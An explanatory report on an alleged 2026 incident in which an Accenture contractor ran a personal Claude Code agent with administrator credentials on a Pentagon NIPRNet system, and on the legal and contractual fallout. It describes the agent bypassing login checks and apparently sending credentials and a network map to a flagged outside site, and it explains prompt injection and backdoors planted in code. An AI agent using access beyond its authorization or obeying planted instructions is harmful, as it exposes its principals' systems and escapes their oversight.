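# What followed the report that an Accenture worker connected a personal Claude Code account to a Pentagon system

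## What WIRED reported and what remains unconfirmed

On 29 October 2026, the technology magazine WIRED published an article by Vittoria Elliott about a worker at Accenture, a consulting company with large US government contracts. Citing unnamed sources, Elliott reported that the worker had connected a Defense Department computing system to a personal account for Claude Code, an AI program that writes software, and that the program then ran on a Pentagon network for about two months. In that time it appears to have sent login details and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture rejects the allegations. The Defense Department does not comment on its networks and has not confirmed that anything happened.

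WIRED's article is the only original reporting so far, and the details below come from outlets that retold it. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes it for the technology site The Next Web and notes that the site had not verified it independently. *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news portal, gives more of the experts' reasoning. *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), from a little-known website, quotes WIRED at some length. All three rely on WIRED's few unnamed sources, so their agreement does not independently confirm its account.

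### The network and the tool

NIPRNet (Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network) carries the Pentagon's unclassified traffic. Staff and contractors use it for email and web browsing, and it connects to the internet behind heavy security. Secret and top-secret work happens on two other networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, which are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet.

The system in WIRED's account, a central one that several intelligence agencies use, holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that officials must protect and must review before release. Cyberpresso's newsletter article *An Accenture Contractor Reportedly Let a Personal Claude Agent Loose* lists some of what CUI can cover, including nuclear submarine propulsion and the exact location and quantity of radioactive material. These examples illustrate the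 category in general and are not evidence that this system held such files.

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, an AI program that writes, runs and deploys code (puts it into operation, usually on a server) using the access its user gives it. Coding agents issue commands themselves, read the results and go on to the next step, often with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it.

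The Pentagon had used Claude before, but in a much more confined form. An interviewee in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* described a model that sat on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment, with no link to weapons or anything else that could act in the real world. Other contractors do use coding agents on military projects, but under supervision. Deloitte's *Army AI Hub*, a setup guide for the consulting firm's Army work, covers Claude Code among other tools and restricts every step to a company laptop, the company's private network and approved tools. The setup WIRED described stands out because it combined a personal account with an administrator's login.

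### Two months on NIPRNet

According to WIRED's sources, the Accenture worker wanted to automate writing code and starting cloud servers, which are computers that a customer switches on and off remotely. The worker therefore gave the agent their own credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who is logging in. In May, Krebs on Security (2026) described a leak from another contractor that included cloud keys, tokens and passwords in plain text.

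The worker's login had administrative rights, so the agent had them too. It could bypass security checks that are part of the normal login. It wrote code, saved it to the system under the worker's identity and, according to Cyberpresso, started servers.

These tasks also required internet access. This part of the account is less certain, but the agent appears to have sent the worker's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website. WIRED withheld the site's name to avoid exposing the system further. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps a public catalog of software flaws, had earlier flagged the site as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers slip instructions to a coding agent and steal credentials through it.

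This kind of weakness is familiar. An agent receives its user's instructions as text, along with the contents of web pages and files, so it can follow instructions a stranger has planted there as though they came from its user. But as Cyberpresso points out, the reporting does not establish that attackers exploited the flaw in this case, and the exact cause of the transfer is unclear. The agent may have sent the data as an ordinary step in a task, without any attacker's involvement.

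After about two months somebody identified the agent and, in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, the vulnerability was "patched". Neither Bot Mutiny nor 凤凰网 reports who noticed the agent or what the patch fixed, which could have been the agent's connection, the worker's account or something in the outside software. WIRED's sources also say that Accenture staff did not treat the matter as urgent and did not at first report it to the government. That allegation is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it met all its obligations.

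### Why the agent had the worker's powers

A computer system identifies users by their credentials, so a program that presents the worker's password or token gets all the worker's rights, and the system's logs record its actions as the worker's own. How much this matters depends on the account. An administrator can typically create servers, change settings and alter code that other people rely on. Extra checks at login, such as a one-time code on a phone, do little about a program that is already working inside the system.

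Organizations limit the danger by giving each account only the rights its task requires, a practice called "least privilege". Running an agent on an administrator's borrowed login is nearly the opposite. eSecurity Planet's *Accenture Confirms Breach After Hacker Claims 35GB Data Theft*, which covers a separate breach at the company, recommends least privilege for development environments.

Military officials were already worried that intruders could get in through AI agents. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, reported on an Army project to use AI agents to defend its networks. An Army official asked for help in doing so without enlarging the "attack surface", the places where an intruder can try to get in, because "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

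Claude Code also sends data out without any third-party website. Its model runs on remote servers, so the text the agent reads to do its work has to be sent there. With a personal account, that data is sent under terms between the worker and Anthropic, and the Pentagon is not a party to them. Retellings of WIRED's article focus on the unnamed website and leave out this transfer, though it would follow from the connection alone, whether or not the agent sent a password anywhere else.

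### Why sending credentials out is dangerous even without misuse

Once a copy of a password is on someone else's server, its owner cannot tell whether the service deleted it, logged it or backed it up. Misuse would also be hard to spot, because a thief who logged in with the worker's credentials would appear in the records as the worker. One of WIRED's sources described the fear that if someone had compromised the outside software, a stranger might be able to enter a secure environment "without anyone knowing".

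The sensible course is to treat such credentials as stolen. After a suspected breach, eSecurity Planet advises replacing credentials immediately, then auditing code and cloud activity and checking whether anyone used the old ones. The audit would be unusually hard in the case WIRED described, because an agent had been writing code under the worker's name for two months. Investigators would have to separate the worker's actions from the agent's before they could look for a third party's. None of the retellings mentions whether anyone replaced the credentials or made these checks.

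The map poses a longer-lasting problem because the layout of a large network stays much the same for years, while an administrator can change a password in minutes. Matt Triner, founder of the Washington IT consulting company Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that a map could help an attacker understand "where the crown jewels are". The seriousness of the leak depends heavily on how much of NIPRNet the map covered, which is unknown. It might have shown a great deal of the network or only the surroundings of one system.

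### The experts' two worries about classified work

Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker who now teaches at the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, gave WIRED two reasons why a problem on an unclassified network might have effects beyond that network.

Pieces of controlled unclassified information (CUI) that are harmless individually can add up to something the government would classify. 凤凰网 relays an example in which one document gives the location of hazardous material and another describes the weak points of the buildings that store it. Each may be unclassified, but a reader with both has something close to a target list. The labels on a system's individual files can therefore understate what a person with access to the whole system could learn, and an administrator's login gives that kind of access.

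Williams also worries that hackers could tamper with code. Programmers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to the classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS. A hacker with stolen credentials could enter the test environment and plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, in one of these tools. The code might behave normally on NIPRNet and do something harmful only after the move, which Williams called "100 percent possible".

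Reviewers are supposed to catch this. The government runs static application security testing, in which a program scans code for known types of weakness without running it. According to 凤凰网, Williams objects that such scans look for mistakes, and a deliberate backdoor may not resemble one. The scans can also miss logic errors that a model makes while generating code, so some risk would remain even without a hacker. AI also produces code far faster than people do, which leaves reviewers with more to read.

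There is certainly a route from unclassified to classified networks, and the Pentagon has planned to use it for AI agents too. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, said of the rollout of Google's agents, "We're starting with unclassified because that's where most of the users are," according to PYMNTS's *Google Deploys AI Agents to Help Pentagon Automate Jobs*. Classified and top-secret networks were to follow. That program was official and has no connection with the Accenture worker.

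Still, Williams's second scenario would require someone to obtain the credentials from the outside website, use them before they stopped working, plant code and get it past review. It would also depend on this particular tool later moving to a classified network. WIRED's sources allege that the credentials may have been exposed, but there is no reported evidence for the rest. Neither 凤凰网 nor Cyberpresso found any indication in the article that hackers had entered a classified or top-secret system.

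### How firm the evidence is

The most specific claims seem to rest on very few people, perhaps one. Constantin and Bot Mutiny both attribute the handover of credentials and the resulting administrative access to "a source", in the singular. A source with knowledge of the incident spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press. Anonymous sourcing is common in security reporting and is no reason to dismiss the account, but outsiders have no document, log or named witness to check.

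The claim about the outside website is weaker than the claim about the agent's access because WIRED qualified it with the word "appears". Some coverage dropped that word. The headline of Collins's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* (2026) presents the transfer as a fact and is worded as if the contractor sent the data. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) kept the qualification.

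The retellings also differ on what kind of environment the agent was working in. Bot Mutiny calls it a "coding environment", where programmers build and test software, while IBTimes UK calls it a "production environment", which usually means the live system people depend on. An agent with administrative rights could do more immediate damage in a production environment. WIRED's sources may have meant a shared platform that served both purposes, but outsiders cannot tell because nobody has published the system's name.

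What happened to the data is unknown. Antipov (2026), in *Один сотрудник, один агент, 2 месяца и административные права*, on a Russian security news site, writes that it is unclear whether the outside service kept the information or whether anyone could have used it. 凤凰网 attributes the same uncertainty about storage to one of WIRED's sources. 商傳媒's *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026), from Taiwan, reports no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's flaw in this incident. That article dates some related events a year too early, so it deserves little weight by itself, but it matches the others on this point. Because the network's owner does not discuss its systems, one would expect a lack of public evidence for a while, whether or not a theft took place.

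The missing detail that matters most in practice is the date. WIRED's sources placed the incident only "earlier this year", so the agent's two months could have ended at almost any point in 2026 before the article came out. The rules changed during that time, as the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic's products in March and issued rules on AI coding tools in September. The agent could, for example, have stopped running in February, before both changes, or run in June and July, between them. WIRED's remark that Defense Department staff are currently barred from using Claude applies to late October and doesn't establish which rules were in force when the worker connected the account.

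## How the Pentagon, Accenture, Anthropic and Congress responded

WIRED's article includes short replies from the Defense Department, Accenture and Anthropic to its requests for comment. News searches up to early December 2026 found no fuller statement from any of them and no public reaction from Congress. The exact wording of the replies therefore matters, especially Accenture's, because its denial rules out less of WIRED's account than it first seems to.

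### The Pentagon

According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson answered that the department "does not comment on the status of its networks or systems". The department would presumably say this whether the story was false, the problem was already fixed or an investigation was still running, so the reply is not evidence for or against the story. Such a policy is reasonable because confirming a leak would reveal to anyone with a copy of the credentials that they were genuine.

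Some of the open questions have little to do with a network's status, though. The department could say whether and when Accenture reported an incident without describing any system. That would settle much of the dispute, since the government should know whether it received a report. The spokesperson's published reply also did not say whether the department had opened an inquiry, whether the Accenture worker still had access, or whether any official had approved the agent.

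There is no public record of the Pentagon penalizing anyone or writing a new rule because of WIRED's article. The Pentagon released its rules on AI coding tools in September, at least a month before the article came out. Those rules could be a reaction to the incident itself, if officials already knew about it, but the retellings of the article don't make that connection.

Reviews and contract decisions are harder to see from outside. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, announces many audits when they begin but generally does not confirm investigations. A contracting office can ask a company to take one person off a project, or decline to extend a contract, without announcing it. Bot Mutiny, 凤凰网 and the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Claude з правами адміна* (2026) mention no such steps, but all three articles appeared within two days of WIRED's, too early for most official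 action.

### Accenture's denial

An Accenture spokesperson told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit," and that the company had met its legal and contractual obligations. When WIRED pressed for more, Accenture did not say who had investigated. It also did not dispute that there had been, in Bot Mutiny's words, "what could be characterized as an incident".

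InternetUA puts this last point more strongly, writing that the company did not deny that the incident happened. Its article retells another outlet's summary of WIRED's report, so the stronger wording adds no evidence. Declining to dispute a claim is also weaker than admitting it, because a spokesperson may be keeping to an agreed text.

The credibility of the denial depends on the investigation, but Accenture has not published the investigation's date, scope or findings. "Independently" could mean that the investigators were an outside law firm, a computer forensics company, or Accenture's own compliance staff working apart from the project team. Any of these might have done a careful job with full access to the logs, but outsiders don't know whether they did or whether the government has seen the results.

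The spokesperson referred to the investigation in the past tense, so it was over by the time Accenture answered WIRED. Somebody must therefore have raised the allegations before the article came out. It could have been a colleague months earlier or WIRED's own reporter.

Accenture's statement and the accounts of WIRED's sources could both be accurate in several ways:

- The investigators may have examined a different allegation. If a complaint accused Accenture of hiding a breach, they could have rejected it while accepting that a worker had connected an agent.
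- The agent may have had all the access the sources describe without any credentials reaching the outside website. WIRED wrote only that it "appears" to have sent them, and the logs may have shown otherwise.
- Accenture may have concluded that the event did not meet the legal definition of an incident it had to report. Staff who saw nothing urgent in it could have reached that view in good faith.
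- Accenture may have reported later. WIRED's sources say that it did not report the incident initially, which leaves room for a later report, and the 72-hour period starts when a contractor discovers an incident. A company that dated its discovery late could consider itself on time.
- The government may already have known. If Pentagon staff found the agent themselves, Accenture may have thought a separate report unnecessary.

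The third and fourth readings fit the published wording best. Both would explain why the spokesperson stressed obligations and why the company did not dispute that there had been an incident. The second is less convincing because Accenture could have said that no credentials had left the network, which would have been much more reassuring. The sources and the company may also simply contradict each other, in which case one of them is wrong.

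Matt Triner, the consultant who commented on the network map, told WIRED that an incident like the one described was "absolutely one that would need to be reported". His comment counts against the third reading, but he was relying on WIRED's description and had no access to Accenture's findings.

### What Accenture stood to lose

Accenture holds more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, according to figures WIRED took from USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database. Nearly $605 million of that, or about 17 percent, is with the Defense Department.

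The figures are contract totals, and federal contracts often run for several years, so they aren't annual income. Accenture's worldwide revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Losing every Pentagon contract would badly hurt its US government business but would not threaten the company as a whole. The larger figure matters because a formal exclusion from federal contracting normally applies across agencies, so a finding at the Pentagon could prevent Accenture from winning new work at other agencies.

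An outcome that severe would be unusual for the conduct of one worker. Losing the contract or starting the next competition at a disadvantage seems more likely. The consequences can also be limited to the individual. In early October, for example, the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after a separate security failure, according to a Reuters report that WIRED cites.

Triner told WIRED that government clients want projects delivered faster and more cheaply, while a contractor that admits to a security incident may lose the contract, according to 凤凰网's summary of his argument. The pressure to deliver makes a coding agent attractive to a worker with too much to do, and the risk of losing the contract gives the employer a reason to say little afterwards. Every large contractor shares this motive, and it is no evidence that Accenture concealed anything. Contractors also have a reason to disclose,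 since a company that hides a breach it had to report may face a worse penalty if the government finds out.

Investors may not learn much about the matter either. Accenture usually publishes its annual report in October and its first-quarter results in the second half of December, so its executives would not ordinarily have held an earnings call between WIRED's article and early December. US-listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Accenture, which has revenue of $70 billion, could reasonably decide that an incident on a customer's unclassified network was not material.

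### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which applies to everyone who uses its models. WIRED quoted two of the policy's rules, one on military infrastructure and one on security controls. In the reply as WIRED reported it, Anthropic did not say whether the worker had broken either rule or whether it had identified the account. It also did not say what data it had received from the Pentagon system, or whether it had contacted the department, which it was then fighting in court.

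Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, two weeks after WIRED's article, but the military clause and the section on compromising computer systems are both older. The military clause was already in Anthropic's June 2024 policy, and *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a page from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows it was still there in April 2026. The section on compromising computer systems dates from September 2025, when Anthropic's *usage policy update* (2025) explained it as a response to the new risks of agents, including its own Claude Code. Both therefore applied to the worker whenever in 2026 the agent ran.

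Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use Claude to "interfere with the operation of military bases and related infrastructure". This clause appears beside bans on disrupting power grids and breaking into election systems, which suggests that Anthropic had sabotage in mind. A worker who automates routine programming for the military has not obviously interfered with its operations, even if the result is a leak. Military contracting does not in itself violate the policy, because the policy does not exclude any industry as such.

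The clause on security controls fits the incident more closely. It bars users from bypassing authentication systems (which check who is logging in), endpoint protection (software that guards individual computers) or monitoring tools "without authorization". WIRED's source described a bypass of this kind at login. The worker had permission to use the system, so a violation would depend on whether that permission covered letting a program use the login. It almost certainly did not, unless someone at the Pentagon had agreed to it.

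Other provisions of the current policy bear more directly on what WIRED described. Users must make sure that their agents follow the rules, including when an agent acts through tools, browsers or connected systems. A user could not excuse a violation by saying that the agent contacted a website on its own.

The other provision is in the version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the contract for individual accounts, that took effect on 8 October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, these terms cover Claude Code when people use it through a Free, Pro or Max plan. Users promise that they have every permission Anthropic needs to process what they submit. A worker who connected a Pentagon system without the government's consent would break that promise as soon as the agent read a protected file, before any password reached a third party.

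### The limits of a policy when the account is personal

Anthropic's Safeguards team monitors for violations and can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The consumer terms also require users to cover Anthropic's losses from a breach, although an individual could hardly pay for serious damage to a military network.

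But closing an account would not cancel a Pentagon password or retrieve a map from somebody else's server. Only the department and its contractors could replace the credentials, and only once they knew about the problem. Prevention is also difficult for Anthropic. Its safeguards can block some of what a model produces, but logging in with a valid password and starting a server are ordinary administrative tasks. The text that reaches the model might show that the system belongs to the military, for example through a network address, but it would not show whether the user had permission.

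The worker's contract with Anthropic mostly protects the company. Anthropic caps its liability to the user at $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is greater, and accepts no responsibility for outside services that the user connects. Anthropic can agree on different use restrictions with government agencies, but those agreements would not cover a worker using a personal plan.

If someone opens a personal account with a work email address, Anthropic may link it to the employer's company account, and the employer's administrator may then be able to monitor and control it. The retellings don't specify which address the worker used. If it was a private one, Accenture could not have noticed the agent this way.

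The consumer terms also allow Anthropic to train its models on what users submit unless they opt out in their settings. Even if they opt out, Anthropic may train on material it has flagged for safety review. If the worker had left training on, text from a government system could have become training data. No source reports that this happened, and Anthropic did not address the possibility in its short reply.

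Anthropic announced the policy that took effect in November three weeks before WIRED's article appeared, so it was not a response to the article. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes an annual revision that mostly clarifies existing rules and adds examples because Claude now does longer and more independent work. The misuse it cites involves influence campaigns, weapons development and surveillance. Another notice, the undated *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, aims to prevent new ways to break widely used encryption, which has no evident connection with an agent using a valid login. There is no public record of Anthropic changing Claude Code or its account terms because of the report.

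### Congress

A news search in early December 2026 found no letter, statement or hearing in which a member of Congress addressed WIRED's report. Lawmakers may still have asked about it privately, since committees that oversee the military often receive closed briefings. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The bill was already public on 8 October, so it cannot be a reaction to WIRED's report.

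Congress had responded much faster in May, after a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leaked passwords and cloud keys. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) first reported the leak on 18 May, and by 22 May members of both houses were demanding answers from CISA.

In that case the contractor had put the credentials on a public website, where outside experts could examine them, and CISA was visibly struggling to cancel them. A lawmaker who wrote to the agency was asking about something that had plainly happened. Anyone writing to the Pentagon about WIRED's report would have to rely on unnamed sources, when the company had issued a denial and the department had refused to comment. The article also came out five days before the midterm elections, when most members were busy campaigning. That may explain the first week or two of silence, but it explains the rest of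 November less well.

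## The duty to report a cyber incident within 72 hours

WIRED's sources allege that Accenture did not at first tell the government about the agent. That would matter legally only if the company had a duty to report it. The best-known such duty is the 72-hour rule, a standard clause in Pentagon contracts. The clause's definition of an incident easily covers what the agent reportedly did, but it is much less clear whether the clause covers the system involved.

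### What the clause requires

The rule comes from *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a clause in the DFARS, the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. *Subpart 204.73*, the part of the DFARS that governs the clause's use, requires it in all Pentagon contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. The clause binds the company that signs the contract, not the individual employee.

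Under the clause, a cyber incident is anything done over a computer network that leads to a "compromise", or that harms or could harm a system or the information in it. A compromise is either a disclosure of information to unauthorized people or a violation of a system's security policy in which an unauthorized disclosure, change or loss "may have occurred", intentionally or not. Neither definition requires a hacker or proof that someone misused the information.

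If the agent sent an administrator's password to an outside website, that was almost certainly a compromise. Even if no password left the network, the event could count as one, because giving a login to an unapproved AI tool probably broke the system's security policy and could have exposed data.

A contractor that discovers an incident covered by the clause must report it within 72 hours, and weekends count. The contractor files the report through DIBNet, a Defense Department web portal, using a digital certificate that the department has approved. The contractor must also work out which computers, servers, data and user accounts the incident affected. That review can easily take longer than three days, so the contractor may have to file a first report before it knows much.

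The contractor must also preserve copies of the affected systems and the relevant network records for at least 90 days after it submits the report, so that the department can request them. The clause gives a company no reason to keep anything if it decides that no incident occurred. Many organizations routinely overwrite their logs, so a company that wrongly decides this in the first week could lose the evidence of its mistake.

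### The Federal Register document

According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED's account of the 72-hour duty cited a June 2026 document in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The date and subject match a 23 June proposal from the FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rules. *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the proposal would give civilian agencies' contractors duties that defense contractors have had for years.

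The 72-hour reporting duty was not in force. A companion notice, the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), invited comments on the paperwork until 24 August and described changes that would follow "if finalized". Even a final version issued in the autumn would probably not have applied to the Accenture worker's project, because a new clause generally binds only contracts that include it.

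The existing FAR has no specific requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) and leaves them largely to individual agencies, according to LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026). For a Pentagon contractor, the 72-hour deadline therefore comes from the DFARS clause. In July the department suspended part of CMMC, its program for checking contractors' security, but confirmed in the memo announcing the suspension that the clause still applied.

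WIRED gave the right deadline for defense contractors but apparently cited a rule that did not yet bind anyone. The difference matters because the FAR proposal and the DFARS clause define an incident differently. The FAR proposal covers actual unauthorized disclosure, improper changes or destruction, and unauthorized access to a system that holds CUI. An earlier version, from January 2025, also covered suspected incidents and allowed only eight hours to report them. The council dropped both provisions, and Mayer Brown notes that it wanted the first reports to be more accurate. Under the DFARS clause, a disclosure that only "may have occurred" can count as an incident.

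### Whose system was it?

The DFARS clause requires contractors to report only two kinds of cyber incident. The first kind affects a "covered contractor information system" or the protected defense information on it. The clause defines such a system as an unclassified one that is "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" and that handles this information. The second kind hampers support that the contract designates as critical to military operations, such as airlift, but nothing in WIRED's account suggests that this happened.

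The system in WIRED's account ran on NIPRNet, which belongs to the Pentagon, and served several intelligence agencies. If government staff operated the system and Accenture's people only worked on it, the clause may not have required a report. This is probably Accenture's strongest legal argument, although the company has not made it publicly.

The answer changes if Accenture operated the system for the government, because clause 252.204-7012 explicitly includes systems that contractors run on the government's behalf. If the company was supplying a cloud service, a separate DFARS clause on cloud computing would also require it to report incidents related to that service. The worker had administrative rights and was starting cloud servers, which is consistent with Accenture operating the system but doesn't prove it, because the Pentagon also gives contractors such rights on systems it runs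 itself.

Who owned the worker's computer could also matter. If it belonged to Accenture and files from the Pentagon system passed through it, the incident may have affected one of the company's own systems, even if the government ran everything at the other end of the connection. The retellings of WIRED's article do not mention whose computer it was.

An exemption from this clause would not have left Accenture free to say nothing. The clause itself preserves any reporting duty in the rest of the contract or in other rules, and several could apply to a government-run system:

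- The contract may contain its own security terms, such as an order to tell the government's project manager about any suspected breach. Outsiders cannot check this because nobody has identified the contract.
- People who receive administrative access to a Pentagon system usually sign an agreement on how they will use it. These agreements commonly forbid sharing a password and require the user to report a suspected compromise. This duty would fall on the worker personally.
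- The military has its own procedures for incidents on its networks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on the subject includes a category for authorized users whose actions expose a system to greater risk, which describes the reported events closely. Some of its deadlines are far shorter than 72 hours.
- If the worker held a security clearance, Accenture may have had to report the conduct under the separate rules for companies that do classified work. Those rules require reports of information that raises doubts about a cleared employee.

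Most of these reports would go to a project manager or security office, not to DIBNet. Accenture could have been right that it owed no DIBNet report and still have broken one of the other duties. WIRED's sources allege that Accenture initially did not report the matter to the government at all.

The FAR proposal would remove some of this uncertainty. As Mayer Brown describes it, an incident would include unauthorized access to "the information system on which CUI resides", with no mention of who owns the system. For each contract, the agency would also have to fill in a form identifying the protected information and stating whether it would be in a government-controlled facility. The January 2025 version, in the Federal Register (2025), was also meant to settle who was responsible for CUI on federal and non-federal systems.

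### An invented timeline

Suppose a worker connects an agent to a covered system on day 0. On day 5 the agent sends a password to an outside website. Nobody notices until 9 a.m. on day 60, when a security analyst finds the agent and sees what it sent. The company must report by 9 a.m. on day 63. If it reports that day, it must keep the evidence until at least day 153.

The 72 hours run from discovery, so Accenture could have reported on time even if, as WIRED reported, the agent ran for two months before it was discovered. Those two months may well show that the company's security was poor, but that would be a breach of a different duty. Neither the date Accenture found out nor the date it told the government is public, so there is no way to tell from public information whether any report was late.

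The clause does not define "discovery", which leaves room for argument. These are four ways to read the same invented events:

| What happens | Discovery | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst finds the agent and recognizes an incident | Day 60 | Day 63 |
| The worker had noticed the sent password on day 20, and the worker's knowledge counts as the company's | Day 20 | Day 23 |
| The company investigates for three weeks and counts from its conclusion | Day 81 | Day 84 |
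| The company concludes that there was no reportable incident | None | None |

The third reading suits a contractor but is hard to defend here, because the analyst already knew on day 60 that a password had gone out. It would be more reasonable if the analyst had seen only an odd login and needed time to find out what it was.

In the fourth case, the company might reason that the worker had permission to use the system, that the agent acted on the worker's instructions, and that there is no sign of an intruder. Even if all of that were true, the company might still have to report, because the duty under the clause depends on whether an unauthorized disclosure may have occurred. The company would have a stronger case for not reporting if its logs showed that nothing left the network, or if the system was not a covered one. Accenture's statement that it met its obligations would be consistent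 with a decision not to report.

The clause also has no exception for incidents the government already knows about. If Pentagon staff had found the agent in the example and called the company, the company would still have had to file a report, though failing to file would have done less practical harm.

### Why contractors may prefer silence

Matt Triner, the IT consultant who told WIRED that such an event had to be reported, also warned that a contractor that admits to one can lose its contract. *Subpart 204.73* of the DFARS is meant to reduce this risk. Under it, a reported incident "shall not, by itself" count as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. The contracting officer, who manages the contract, must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the company complied. The department must also protect commercial secrets in the report from unauthorized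 release.

Despite these protections, the officer may still weigh the incident in an overall assessment, and the department may share information from the report with criminal or counterintelligence investigators. The protections also do little about a client who trusts the company less. An agency choosing between two similar bids next year may prefer the company that didn't leak its network map, and it would be hard to show that the report was the reason. Triner's point is plausible, although the retellings give no figures on how often contractors lose work after reporting, and he runs a company in the same market.

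Another possible explanation, besides fear of losing the contract, is that Accenture staff did not initially see the matter as serious, as WIRED's sources say. People who think a colleague merely took a shortcut may never tell the lawyers who would know about DIBNet.

### What silence can cost

According to Mayer Brown, a contractor whose security fails can lose the contract, be suspended or debarred (excluded from federal contracts temporarily or for longer), or be liable under the False Claims Act if it misrepresented its security. Under that act, anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment can owe the government three times its losses, plus a five-figure penalty for each claim. An invoice can count as a false claim if the company is hiding a serious breach of the contract.

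The Justice Department has applied the act to cybersecurity since 2021 through its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, and knowingly failing to report a breach was among the initiative's stated targets from the start. Several defense contractors settled in 2025:

- MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, agreed in March to pay $4.6 million. It had given the Pentagon a security score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later told it that the true score was minus 142, but it did not correct the record for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena.
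- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the Raytheon business involved, agreed in May to pay $8.4 million over allegations that an internal network used for 29 Pentagon contracts and subcontracts lacked required protections.
- Aero Turbine, a company that maintains military jet engines, and its private equity owner agreed in July to pay $1.75 million. The allegations included giving sensitive defense files to an unauthorized software company in Egypt. They had disclosed the problems themselves, and the Justice Department gave them credit for it.
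- Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed in September to pay $875,000 over allegations that included a false security score and missing antivirus software in a laboratory.

None of these settlements was based on a missed 72-hour deadline, so they are imperfect guides. MORSECORP's case is the closest parallel to an unreported incident, because the company allegedly withheld bad news about its security from its client. Aero Turbine's case suggests that owning up can earn more lenient treatment, even after sensitive files have gone to an outsider.

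The sums are small for a company of Accenture's size. The Raytheon settlement equals about 1.4 percent of Accenture's $605 million in Pentagon contracts. Exclusion from new contracts would cost far more. Another federal purchasing rule allows the government to exclude a company whose senior managers knowingly fail to disclose credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation.

Whether a company saves money by hiding an incident also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reporting an incident would certainly cost a company $5 million in lost work, while hiding it would cost $30 million if the government found out. Hiding it would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery were below one in six. Every colleague who knows about the incident raises that chance, and the act gives them a reason to speak by letting a private person sue on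 the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The former Raytheon employee who brought that case was due to receive about $1.5 million.

A case over a missing report would still be difficult to win. The government would have to prove that the company knew its claim was false and that the failure to report mattered to the decision to pay. A contractor that honestly believed it had no duty to report would have a good defense, even if a court later disagreed with its reading of the clause. It would also help the contractor if Pentagon officials knew about the agent and kept paying the invoices. But a company whose staff had warned that the event was reportable would have a much weaker defense.

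There is no public False Claims Act case over the events WIRED described. This is weak evidence that none exists, because private suits under the act stay sealed for at least 60 days, and courts often extend the seal for much longer. A suit filed on the day of WIRED's article would still be sealed in early December.

### The indictment of a former Accenture manager

Federal prosecutors were already pursuing a former Accenture manager over security claims about a different system. On 9 December 2025, a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer on charges of misleading the government about the security of a cloud platform used by the Army and other agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) describes her employer only as a Virginia-based contractor, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee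 with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies it as Accenture Federal Services, Accenture's US government business.

Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 Hillmer claimed the platform had security controls it lacked, despite repeated warnings about missing access controls, logging and monitoring. The claims concerned FedRAMP, the program that checks cloud services for federal use, and the Pentagon's own requirements. She allegedly hid problems from outside assessors and told others to do the same during demonstrations. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ brings individual criminal charges for FedRAMP fraud*, the government contracts at issue were worth more than $250 million.

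She faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. The maximum sentences are 20 years for wire fraud, 10 for major fraud and five for each obstruction count. The wire fraud counts are based on allegedly false statements in assessment documents sent to the government in 2020 and 2021, according to the law firm WSGR.

These are allegations, and the law presumes Hillmer innocent. The case had not reached trial when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued an opinion in 2026. According to the opinion, she asked prosecutors in February for a bill of particulars, a more detailed statement of the charges.

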